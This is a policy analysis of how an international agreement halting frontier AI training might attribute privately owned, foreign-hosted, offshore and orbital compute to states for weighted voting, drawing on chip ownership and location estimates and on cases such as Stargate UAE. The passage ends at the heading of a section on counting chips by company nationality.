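# Attributing privately owned and offshore AI compute to states for voting weight

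## What would be counted, and who holds the chips now

Developers train the most capable AI systems on very large numbers of specialised chips. The chips are expensive and draw a great deal of power, and few companies can design or make them, so a government can count chips far more easily than it can count ideas or researchers. Most proposals for a halt (an international agreement to stop frontier AI training until its members decide to resume) therefore work by limiting "compute", which here means the computing power of these chips.

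A halt also needs a way to end. The member states could vote on it, with more votes going to states that have more compute. This has some logic, since the states with the most chips give up the most by stopping and could move fastest if they restarted. But companies, rather than states, own most of the chips, and many companies keep some of theirs abroad. The members would therefore have to agree on which state each chip counts for before they could add up the votes.

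### The formula

A state's vote weight is its share of the members' compute:

vote weight = compute attributed to the state ÷ compute attributed to all members

Suppose members A, B and C own 60, 30 and 10 units of compute, so their voting weights are 60, 30 and 10 percent. If 15 of A's units belong to its companies but are in data centers in B, counting chips by location gives A and B 45 percent each, though nobody has bought or moved a chip. Membership also changes the result. If B stays out of the agreement, the total no longer includes its chips, and A's weight when counting by owner rises from 60 to 86 percent.

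The International Monetary Fund also weights its members' votes. Each member has a fixed number of basic votes, plus further votes that depend on its Special Drawing Rights, the Fund's unit of account (Kurz, *Computing the Power Distribution in the IMF*, 2016). Basic votes guarantee small members a minimum. The plain compute formula has no such minimum, so a state with no chips would have no vote on a risk it shares with everyone else.

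Kurz also stresses that a member's share of the votes differs from its influence. One standard measure of influence, the Banzhaf index, counts how often a member's departure would turn a winning coalition into a losing one. If members A, B and C have 60, 30 and 10 votes, A wins every simple-majority vote alone, and the other two have no influence. Under a two-thirds rule, A needs either B or C, so those two have equal power even though B has three times as many votes. Under a three-quarters rule, A and B each have a veto and C's votes never matter. Kurz found that Banzhaf shares in the IMF are rather sensitive to the size of the majority required. States negotiating over a compute vote would therefore have to settle the majority and the attribution rule together, because each state's power depends on both.

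### How existing halt proposals allocate decisions

No published proposal for a halt appears to weight votes by compute. The most detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligent AI. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of AI training, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

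The draft gives decisions to an Executive Council whose initial members are the United States and China. The Council can take new steps only by consensus, and each member can veto decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement day to day. The head of that body can change the training thresholds at once if inaction poses a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Other states may join the Council later, though Scher and colleagues leave open which ones and expect this to depend on negotiation and relative bargaining strength. They suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, such as a years-long record of success in alignment research (the work of making AI systems reliably pursue intended goals), strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored development project. They attach no voting formula to these conditions, and in practice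 the United States and China would each have to agree.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) reviewed how existing agreements end, including the Washington Naval Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement. He found that none sets criteria for its own complete termination; they mostly regulate how a single state may leave. For an AI agreement between the NATO states and China, he recommends a five-year term, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on those conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. If unanimity seems too unlikely, Finke suggests designating a subset of signatories whose agreement would be enough. He does not say how to choose the subset, but a compute-weighted majority would be one way to do it without naming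 states in the treaty text.

The wider literature is no closer to a weighted vote. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists the main international proposals, including an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, a chip agreement modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and a "pause button" with chip registries, and places all of them at the conceptual or early negotiation stage. Some of the proposed measures would still help with a vote. *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on the MIRI thresholds, would have states track chip production closely so that only monitored data centers receive new chips. A halt with that kind of tracking would produce much of the inventory a weighted vote needs, though inspectors would need it to show only where each chip is and what it is doing, not who owns it.

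Tying votes to compute at all also calls for caution. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause between two rival countries and finds that as available compute grows, a secret project can reach the frozen frontier sooner, leaving the other side less time to respond. In one worked example, the pause remains supportable for 18.9 months. Weighting votes by current holdings would give every member another reason to buy chips during the pause, which, on Gan's account, would make the pause harder to sustain. Fixing the weights on a date before the pause begins would remove that incentive, but the count would soon be out of date.

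### The parties behind one chip

"Holds" can mean several things, because at least eight parties can have some claim on a single AI chip, and they often come from different countries. Oracle, for example, leases its data centers and spends the vast majority of its capital budget on the computing equipment inside them, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI. It is also one of the main suppliers of compute to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, so the building, the chips and the models running on them can belong to three different companies. Lenders can have a claim too, and they can also be foreign. theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, reports that the French developer Mistral borrowed $830 million from seven banks, including HSBC and Japan's MUFG, for a data center near Paris with 13,800 Nvidia chips.

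| Party | Connection to the chip | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Host state | Has legal and physical power over the site | France, for Mistral's data center |
| Building owner | Provides the site, often on a lease | Oracle's landlords |
| Chip owner | Buys the hardware | Oracle |
| Cloud operator | Runs the machines and rents them out | Microsoft, Amazon, Google |
| User | Trains and runs models on the chip | OpenAI |
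| Financier | Lends against the project or takes a stake in it | HSBC and MUFG, for Mistral |
| Designer | Creates the chip and sells it or keeps it | Nvidia; Google for its own chips |
| Manufacturer | Fabricates the chip | TSMC in Taiwan |

Sometimes one company fills most of these rows. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, owns them, operates them in its cloud and trains its own models on them. Other cases involve a longer chain of companies than the table shows. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft rents some compute from smaller cloud companies and rents it out again to its own customers. Joint ventures or special-purpose companies (firms set up to hold one project) also own part of some data centers that the public associates with a single brand. These include some sites of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and will include Meta's planned Hyperion site.

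Anyone who publishes a figure for who owns AI compute has to choose how to assign ownership. Epoch AI credits rented chips to the cloud company rather than the tenant, attributes ownership without strict legal criteria, and advises against reading its figures as a statement of financial assets. These conventions are sensible for a researcher who wants to know which companies control compute. A treaty would need firmer ones, because a state that lost votes under an informal convention would contest it.

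### Who owns the chips

Chips differ enormously in speed, so counting them one by one would be meaningless. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, or H100e, after the Nvidia chip. To calculate it, Epoch AI takes the peak number of 8-bit operations that a chip can perform per second, divides it by the H100's figure, and multiplies by the number of chips:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit speed of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit speed of an H100)

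Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). If a chip has no 8-bit mode, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit speed instead. The MIRI draft defines its own H100e by 16-bit speed, so the two units do not always match. Two fleets with the same H100e may perform quite differently, because memory, bandwidth and software matter too. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, where raw speed is usually the bottleneck. The unit therefore suits a vote about training, though the same chips spend much of their time serving users.

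By this measure, ownership is very concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American data-center companies, the "hyperscalers" Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had around 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Its TPUs accounted for almost 4 million of that. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, less than any one of the largest American owners, and their share had been falling.

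If every chip counted for its owner's home country, and every country with chips took part, the chips of five companies alone would give the United States at least 71 percent of the votes. That is enough for a simple or two-thirds majority without allies. China, which the MIRI draft makes an equal partner with a veto, would have about 5 percent. It seems to have little reason to join a halt on those terms unless the required majority were high enough to restore its veto, which would mean something close to unanimity.

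The Chinese figure leaves out chips smuggled into China in breach of American export controls and compute that Chinese companies rent from data centers abroad. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist of more than 100,000 smuggled Nvidia chips in 2024. Even if all of them were H100s, 100,000 would be only half a percent of the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI doubts that smuggling comes close to closing the gap. The rented compute may matter more for a vote, because better customs data would not settle which state those chips should count for.

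The remaining quarter or so of the world's compute is held by smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale, developers that buy their own hardware, ordinary businesses, and research bodies such as the American national laboratories. "Sovereign AI" projects also fall partly in this group. Nvidia uses that term for investments supported by governments outside the United States, and they made up around 15 percent of its AI sales in 2025. Epoch AI notes that even these projects seem to belong mostly to companies. A rule that counted only government-owned chips would therefore leave out nearly all the relevant compute.

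### Who uses them

OpenAI owned very little hardware at the end of 2025 but used more compute than any other AI developer, according to the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The figures below include compute used for research, training and running models for customers.

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
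|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the world total in operation at the time at about 16 million, so well over half of all running compute was doing something else, such as ranking advertisements, powering search features or serving other cloud customers. It is debatable whether that larger part should carry votes on a halt to frontier training. The argument for counting it is that general-purpose AI chips can switch from advertisements to training, so their current use is weak evidence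 of what they could do after a halt ends.

Counting chips by user rather than by owner would hardly change the American total, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent mainly from other American companies. It would matter a good deal for a Chinese developer that rents from an American cloud in Malaysia, or for a European developer that has no chips of its own.

### How good the estimates are

Because no register exists, Epoch AI estimates these numbers from chip sales, which it derives mainly from vendors' reported revenue and average prices, and then divides the chips among buyers. Nvidia has said repeatedly that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-center revenue. Financial analysts have estimated the individual shares, putting Microsoft at about 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue through 2024, which Epoch AI converts to about 21 percent of data-center revenue. Epoch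 AI then compares the results with each company's capital spending. For instance, it raised Meta's share from about 11 to about 13 percent because Meta's spending was rising rapidly in 2025.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* expresses the most confidence in its Nvidia figures and the least in those for Trainium, Amazon's own chip. Evidence on who buys AMD's chips is thin. The count assigns all of Google's TPUs to Google and all of Huawei's chips to China, which was reasonable for 2025 but gets harder to defend as TPUs go on sale to outside customers such as Anthropic. A vendor may also book a sale when it delivers chips to a server assembler, weeks or months before they run anywhere, so 20 million H100e sold could mean only 16 million in use.

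Estimates of use often begin with electricity. OpenAI has disclosed about 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To estimate chip numbers from power, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* assumes that OpenAI's new capacity in a given year has the same mix of chips that Nvidia sold, after allowing for a delay. In its example, a developer adds 100 megawatts in a year when Nvidia sold equal numbers of two chips, one drawing 1,500 watts installed and the other 1,000. The power splits 60 to 40, giving 40,000 chips of each kind. If the developer bought mostly the newer chip, its actual compute would be higher than the estimate. For developers that disclose less, Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) relies on spending and other indirect evidence, and states that some guesswork is involved.

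The ranges are wide for allocating votes. Epoch AI runs each model many times with different plausible inputs and reports the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles. For Google's TPUs, that range is 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e, and the difference of 1.4 million is larger than the total that Chinese companies officially own. Some of this uncertainty would not affect the vote. If Epoch AI has attributed chips to Microsoft that belong to Oracle, the American total stays the same. Errors matter when they assign chips to the wrong country or change the world total. Ownership by country is least clear for the quarter of compute outside the hyperscalers and China.

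The estimates are also nearly a year old, in a market where OpenAI planned to spend roughly three times as much on compute in 2026 as in 2025. They are good enough to show that American companies own most of the world's AI compute, but not to settle a vote decided by a few percentage points.

### Three rules for assigning a chip

Epoch AI's ownership data do not record where the chips are. The best starting point for that, and for a clear account of the alternative ways to attribute compute, is *AI Compute Sovereignty*, an Oxford Internet Institute study by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu. It divides the question of what governments mean by "sovereignty" over compute into three: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, which country the companies that own the data centers come from, and which country the chip vendors come from. The study is not about votes, but each question yields a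 rule for attributing compute to states.

An Nvidia chip that Microsoft owns and operates in Brazil would count for Brazil under a location rule. It would count for the United States under a nationality rule, provided the treaty has a legal test of a company's nationality. Under an origin rule, it would count for the United States if origin means where the chip was designed, or for Taiwan if it means where the chip was manufactured. The choice of rule alone could determine whether Brazil has any voting weight.

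Hawkins and colleagues examined nine public cloud providers that make up about 70 percent of the global market: Amazon, Google and Microsoft from the United States, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China, and Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud from Europe. They went through the providers' public websites and customer menus and counted "cloud regions", each a cluster of large, connected data centers. OECD's *The geography of AI compute* also describes this method. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the study found 225 regions, and that 132 of them, in 33 countries, offered AI chips. Of those countries, 24 had chips suitable for training and nine had hardware suited only to running finished models. Brazil was the only host in South America and South Africa the only one in Africa.

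The United States, China and the European Union had similar numbers of the 132 regions on their territory, with 26, 22 and 27 respectively. But only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had AI regions on their own soil that a domestic company operated. Most of the chips were Nvidia's, and the vast majority were made in Taiwan.

The near balance on territory does not show how votes would be distributed. The United States has 20 percent of the regions in this count, but five American companies own 71 percent of the compute. Part of the gap exists because American companies build abroad. But the census also counts regions rather than chips, so a site with a few hundred chips counts as much as one with a hundred thousand. It covers only public clouds, which excludes Meta because it has no cloud business, and it also omits Oracle. Together, the two companies own a substantial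 part of the American fleet.

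## Counting chips by where they stand

To apply a location rule, inspectors identify every site that holds AI chips, assign its compute to the state on whose territory it stands, and add up the sites in each state:

state's compute = sum over its sites of (number of chips × H100e per chip)

Who owns or rents the chips doesn't affect the result. This is the rule's main attraction, because inspectors can find a building far more easily than they can trace a chain of leases and subsidiaries.

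The treaty would still have to define a site. Epoch AI treats buildings as one data center if they are near each other, usually less than 10 kilometers apart, share a hardware owner or facility operator, and run AI chips. Near a border, this definition could combine buildings in different countries. For example, Epoch AI tracks a site in Johor Bahru, a Malaysian city across a narrow strait from Singapore, where a 10-kilometer circle could include parts of both countries. Counting each building separately would avoid this problem. The members would also need to agree on a list of territories. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins present an October 2023 census of cloud regions that lists Hong Kong separately from mainland China, because its legal system is partly separate, and gives Taiwan its own row. China would be unlikely to accept either choice in a treaty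 that allocates votes.

The rule must also define when a chip starts to count, because many of the largest sites exist only as plans. A 2025 ranking on Voronoi, a site for data graphics, listed the United Arab Emirates (UAE) at more than 23 million H100e, second only to the United States, and China at 400,000. Yet Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put all the chips delivered worldwide at roughly 15 million H100e in late 2025. The ranking must therefore include planned sites. If votes were based on it, the UAE would hold more than a quarter of the world's votes, mostly for sites that had not been built. A workable rule would count only chips that are installed and able to run.

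### Compute by country

Researchers have estimated national shares in two ways: by locating data centers and by tracking chip shipments. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025), which presents a dataset of AI supercomputers, is the best-known early example of the first approach. In the May 2025 data, Epoch AI found that about three-quarters of the computing performance was in the United States and 15 percent was in China. Germany, Japan and France had marginal shares, although they have long run large scientific supercomputers. The dataset covers only known clusters, which are a small part of the world's total. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used Epoch AI's cluster data, treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

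Epoch AI has since extended the search for sites. It finds data centers through announcements, news reports and other databases, then estimates each site's power and compute from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. This method covers the largest sites well. Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, has 1,475,000 H100e, which is more than all Chinese companies officially owned at the end of 2025. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent as much. But the method misses most of the world's chips. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that the 60 or so large sites Epoch AI was tracking in July 2026, including some still under construction, represented about 27 percent of deployed compute. Three of the sites were in China.

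Following shipments gives wider coverage. Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory, so customs records can show where they go next. On this basis, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of AI compute has ended up in the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. Citing the same research, the Taiwanese outlet yam News (2026) reports that the United States took 78 percent of new compute in the first half of 2026. It also reports that China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number. A treaty that counted chips without adjusting for speed would therefore nearly double China's weight.

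| Estimate | Period | United States | China | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known AI clusters | May 2025 | About 75% | 15% | Clusters with public evidence; Chinese figure is a lower bound |
| Chip imports and Chinese production | Since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | Most of the world's AI chips, through customs data |
| New compute only | First half of 2026 | 78% | Not given | Chips acquired in those six months |
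| Large data centers | July 2026 | Most sites | 3 of 60 or so sites | About 27% of deployed compute |

The European Union hosted less than 5 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study of data-center economics for the Carnegie Endowment. The study also found that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to have less computing power than the one site Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana.

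Counting chips by location would give the United States about the same weight as counting them by owner, at over 70 percent. China's share would roughly double, from 5 percent to 10. Smuggled chips, which the ownership figure leaves out, may explain much of the difference. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of the country's compute. A strict location rule would count those chips for China, but to claim the votes, the Chinese government would have to declare hardware that reached the country in breach of American export controls.

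Smuggling also weakens the customs method. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz finds that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. An analyst who used only the Malaysian records would assign about $3 billion of servers to Malaysia instead of China. An error that large could exceed a small host's entire holding.

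Cloud companies could settle many of these questions from their own inventories, but they treat the number of chips in each region as highly confidential, so a halt would have to require them to disclose it. Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed ten experts, including three from large cloud providers, and none was willing or able to give a figure.

### Stargate UAE

The effect of a location rule is clearest in the Gulf states, because they are building very large data centers that rely on American chips and partly serve American developers. The biggest is a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. Its first part is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster named after the Stargate venture of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the campus as part of an agreement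 between the U.S. and UAE governments and names G42, an Emirati AI company, as the consortium's leader.

G42 is a company with very close ties to the state. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the national security adviser and the president's brother, controls it, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report. Microsoft, an American company, paid $1.5 billion for a minority stake and a board seat in 2024, according to Arab News' *Oil to algorithms*. The same article reports that G42 owns most of Khazna, which Data Center Map's *Stargate UAE* names as the developer of the site.

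| Role at Stargate UAE | Company | Home state |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | Khazna, a G42 subsidiary | UAE |
| Chip owner | Probably G42 | UAE |
| Operators, as announced in 2025 | OpenAI and Oracle | United States |
| Main user | OpenAI | United States |
| Chip designer | Nvidia | United States |

Investment flows both ways between the UAE and the United States. The first gigawatt will cost at least $30 billion, and in return for access to American technology, the UAE agreed to invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States. Regional funds are also reportedly discussing joining a $20 billion to $30 billion OpenAI financing round, according to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*. Emirati investors could therefore own part of the company that uses the chips in the UAE. A location rule counts the whole site for the UAE regardless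 of these financial ties.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, updated in November 2026, lists no running compute, so counting chips by location currently gives zero for this site. It projects that the first 200 megawatts, with 253,000 H100 equivalents, will start in December, and that the full gigawatt, with about 2 million, will follow around January 2028. These projections rest on a satellite image that was a year old at the time of the update and on progress at a similar Emirati data center that ran more than a year late. In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still gave 2026 as the expected start of the first phase.

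The first phase would give the UAE computing power equal to a little over 1 percent of the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The full cluster would add about 9 percent on the same basis, close to China's share, although the world total will have grown a great deal by 2028. A halt to construction in January 2027 would fix the UAE's share, and so its vote, near the lower figure, and its government might well refuse to join unless the count included chips it had already ordered.

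American conditions also limit how fast the site can fill with chips. Compute-policy researcher Lennart Heim says in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that the United States extended its chip controls in 2023 to groups of countries including the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The Biden administration then supported Microsoft's partnership with G42 but added further constraints, including a worldwide licensing framework that the government has since rescinded, according to CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft*. Under the current arrangement, the UAE has agreed to cut its AI ties with China. Epoch AI infers from reports of the export agreements that G42, Oracle or both can acquire 100,000 leading Nvidia chips a year. At about 2.5 H100e per chip, a year's allowance would roughly fill the first phase. Reaching 2 million H100e by early 2028 would require faster chips, a larger allowance or both.

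### Humain's Saudi data centers

The main data center builder in Saudi Arabia is Humain, a company backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported in September 2026 that Humain was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors for data centers and planned more than 6 gigawatts of capacity in the kingdom. The company said the work was on schedule despite the war with Iran. One project, announced in November 2025, is a 500-megawatt data center that Humain would develop with xAI (now part of SpaceXAI), which would use the compute.

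The plans are much larger than the known supply of chips. In the same month, the US Commerce Department authorized Humain and G42 each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. Each allowance is about 90,000 H100e. At Stargate UAE's ratio of compute to power, the planned 6 gigawatts would support more than 7 million H100e. A declaration based on planned power could therefore overstate Saudi compute about eightyfold, compared with Humain's first authorization. Inspectors would need to know how many chips have arrived at each building, who owns them and whether they are running.

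### What a host state can do

The argument for giving the votes to the host state begins with enforcement. Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that a state with territorial jurisdiction over compute is better placed than other states to impose its rules on it. A government can write laws that cover its companies' computers abroad, but it may struggle to enforce them, and other states may contest them. The host can send officials to the data center, require checks when a developer brings in data and algorithms, demand records, and stop work that breaks the rules.

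The host government's control over electricity is just as direct. The full Abu Dhabi campus could draw power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). No company could hide a load of that size from the grid operator or easily replace the grid's supply. Generators on site would weaken the government's control, though it could still block fuel deliveries. A host can also tax the operator, refuse permits for an expansion and, as a last resort, seize the hardware.

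During a halt, all of these powers would help the other members. Foreign inspectors can enter a data center only if the host admits them, and the host's police would have to act if an operator restarted a banned training run. Giving votes to the host rewards it for this work and gives states with few AI companies of their own, such as Malaysia, a reason to join an agreement that needs their cooperation.

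Territory is an incomplete measure of control. In their *AI supply chain country report* (2026), Liu and Turobov compare the AI supply chain activities located in each country with those linked to companies headquartered there. Swiss companies are linked to nine of the recorded activities, but only one of these takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam has the opposite pattern, with four activities on its territory and one linked to Vietnamese companies. They conclude that neither an activity's location nor a company's headquarters alone establishes government control.

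### Hosts that cannot use the chips

A state's power over the chips it hosts is mostly the power to stop others from using them. Using the chips itself is harder, and a state that cannot do so gives up less during a halt and could not move fast afterward.

If the UAE seized the chips at Stargate UAE, it would also need engineers who can keep a very large cluster running, replacement parts, and software that Nvidia and the operators normally maintain. It would have no right to OpenAI's models, and the United States could refuse all further shipments. American officials have already considered tighter limits than the current ones. IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025) cites a July 2025 Wall Street Journal report that they had discussed cutting off G42's direct access to AI chips. G42 then expected about 20 percent of the chips in the US–UAE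 deal. If the officials had cut it off, the UAE might have hosted the other chips without a right to use any of them, and a location rule would still have counted them all toward its voting weight.

The UAE is better placed than most hosts, since it has a large AI company with ties to the government. A country whose only AI data center belongs to a foreign cloud provider may have no domestic organization able to run it. Its chips may also be of little use for frontier training. In the October 2023 census, many countries offered only Nvidia's V100, a 2017 chip that Lehdonvirta and colleagues regard as better suited to running models than to developing them. Location is also weak evidence of who benefits from a site because, as Pilz and colleagues point out, customers can use many of these systems remotely.

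Such a host would mainly lose rent, tax and electricity sales in a halt, much less than a developer would lose by not training its next model. The treaty could discount chips that the host cannot lawfully use, but inspectors would then have to examine contracts and export licenses for every site, and the rule would lose the simplicity that makes it appealing.

A better defense of the host's vote is that the host government can, in practice, block a data center from restarting, whatever the treaty says. If a weighted majority lifted the halt over the objections of several large hosts, those hosts could refuse permits or electricity, and the chips on their territory would stay idle. Counting chips by location at least gives those states a say in a decision they would have to carry out. But this argument supports giving hosts only part of the weight for the chips on their soil, because the company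 and its home government can also keep the chips from running.

### Moving chips to change votes

Under a location rule, a company that chooses where to put its chips also chooses which state gets the votes. If the total is 20 million H100e, one percentage point is 200,000 H100e. That much capacity would cost about $6 billion, based on the projected cost of Stargate UAE's first phase. The votes themselves cost the owner much less, because it still gets a working data center and loses only the difference in value between the best location for its business and the best one for the vote.

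The difference in a data center's value between two countries may be small. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled the lifetime value of the same 100-megawatt data center in ten countries and found that speed mattered most. A one-year delay would cost an American site about $543 million, or about 5.5 percent of its value. They estimated that projects take about 22 months from approval to first operation in the UAE and 24 in the United States, not counting any delays from the Iran war. A company that wanted to move votes from Washington to Abu Dhabi would therefore lose little by building there, if it could get the export licenses. Moving votes to Germany, the slowest of the ten countries, would cost far more.

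A company couldn't build a new site between the announcement of a vote and the count, because construction takes two years, but it could move servers into spare space in an existing building much sooner. A halt would also make such moves cheaper, because companies normally lose revenue while their chips are offline, and chips already idled by the halt earn none.

Moving chips between two members that vote the same way doesn't affect the vote, because their combined weight stays the same. But a developer that wanted to resume training could move its chips from a cautious state to one that favored lifting the halt, and each percentage point of voting weight moved would shift the margin by two points toward lifting it. The developer could also move chips outside the membership, which would raise the voting share of every member except the one that lost them.

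The treaty could count chips where they stood on a fixed past date, or average each site's chip count over several years. A three-year average would give a chip that arrived six months before the vote only a sixth of its full weight in the new country. It would also delay full credit for genuine new construction, which would hurt the Gulf states most.

### War damage

Events in 2026 showed that a state could lose its data centers to an attack. After American and Israeli strikes on Iran began in February, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to The Straits Times. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target.

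Six people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the UAE was revising the Abu Dhabi campus as a result. Most of it would probably become a network of data centers across the country, some of them underground, with air defenses, while the first phase would go ahead with extra protection. G42 said work was progressing as planned. Dispersing the chips within the UAE would not change the country's total, but inspectors would have more sites to visit, and satellites would reveal less about the underground ones.

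It is unclear how much AI compute the attacks destroyed. Servers can survive damage to the building that houses them, and an Amazon data center may hold few AI chips. The October 2023 census found three cloud regions in the UAE and one in Bahrain, none of which offered any of the Nvidia chips the researchers looked for. Amazon may have added some before the attacks, but the most publicized damage to data centers in the war might still have changed an AI compute count very little.

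A successful attack on a large AI site, however, could raise the attacker's voting weight under a location rule that removed destroyed chips from the count at once. Suppose again that members A, B and C host 60, 30 and 10 units of compute. If A destroys half of B's chips, the total falls to 85, and A's weight rises from 60 to 71 percent. Under a two-thirds rule, A could now lift the halt alone. The attacker's gain would be largest if the target was a large, concentrated site.

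Keeping the victim's weight at the last verified count would remove the reward for attacking. The victim would hold votes for chips that no longer exist, so the treaty would need a time limit, such as how long rebuilding normally takes. It would also have to distinguish attacks from ordinary losses, and a government whose data center burned down would have a reason to blame an enemy.

### Data centers under foreign law

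Some data centers stand in one country but operate under the law of another. Estonia has kept copies of important government data in Luxembourg since the late 2010s under a treaty that protects the premises much as diplomatic law protects an embassy. Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's consent. This "data embassy" is meant to keep the Estonian state working after a disaster or an invasion, and it needs few if any AI chips.

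Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law would apply the idea to commercial computing. The kingdom's communications regulator published the draft for consultation in April 2025. It describes three kinds of hub. In a private hub, a foreign government would run a data center for its own use under its own law. In an extended hub, a company would run the site for customers under the law of a foreign state that has an agreement with the kingdom. In a virtual hub, the site would remain under Saudi law, but customers' content would be under the law of a designated foreign state.

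A rule based purely on geography would count the chips in all three kinds of hub for Saudi Arabia. That seems right for the virtual hub, since the Saudi government keeps its powers over the building. A private hub is different, because the kingdom would have promised not to use the powers of inspection and seizure that justify the host's vote. It could still break that promise, and the chips would still depend on Saudi electricity. The treaty could make an exception and count chips for the foreign state if the host has given up the right to enter the building. Without this exception, a foreign government could run its own chips in its own facility while the host received the voting weight for them.

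### Data centers at sea and in orbit

Offshore sites can lack a host state. AIAIAI.FYI's *Energy & data centers*, a news digest, relays a Wall Street Journal report from December 2026 that Panthalassa raised $250 million for wave-powered floating data centers in the Pacific. At Stargate UAE's cost per unit of compute, the whole sum would buy about 8,000 H100e, so these data centers would have almost no effect on a vote today.

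Which state has jurisdiction over an offshore data center depends partly on its distance from shore. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a coastal state has sovereignty over the waters up to 12 nautical miles out, so a data center there would count as if it stood on land. Out to 200 nautical miles, the coastal state has exclusive jurisdiction over artificial islands and over installations used for economic purposes. Beyond that, a ship is under the jurisdiction of the state whose flag it flies. A floating data center might be a ship or an installation, and the convention does not specify which.

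Relying on the flag would make it easy to move votes between states. Shipowners already register much of the world's fleet in Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, often with little other connection to those countries. A company could register a floating data center there too, and a small state could gain voting weight by offering low registration fees. Its government would have the legal right to inspect the vessel but might not have a ship that could reach it.

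Elon Musk and others want to put data centers in orbit, where no state has territory. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers a space object has jurisdiction and control over it, so that state is the natural substitute for a host state. The choice of registry is narrower than the choice of a ship's flag, because only a launching state may register the object. A launching state is one that launches the object, arranges the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. If several states qualify, they must agree on which one registers it.

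A satellite's state of registry would lack most of the powers that make a host's claim persuasive. It could not easily send inspectors to the satellite or cut off its power. It could order the operator to shut the chips down only if its courts could reach the operator or the ground stations. The treaty might do better to count orbital chips for the state that licenses and supervises the operator, which would usually be the company's home state.

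## Counting chips by the nationality of the company
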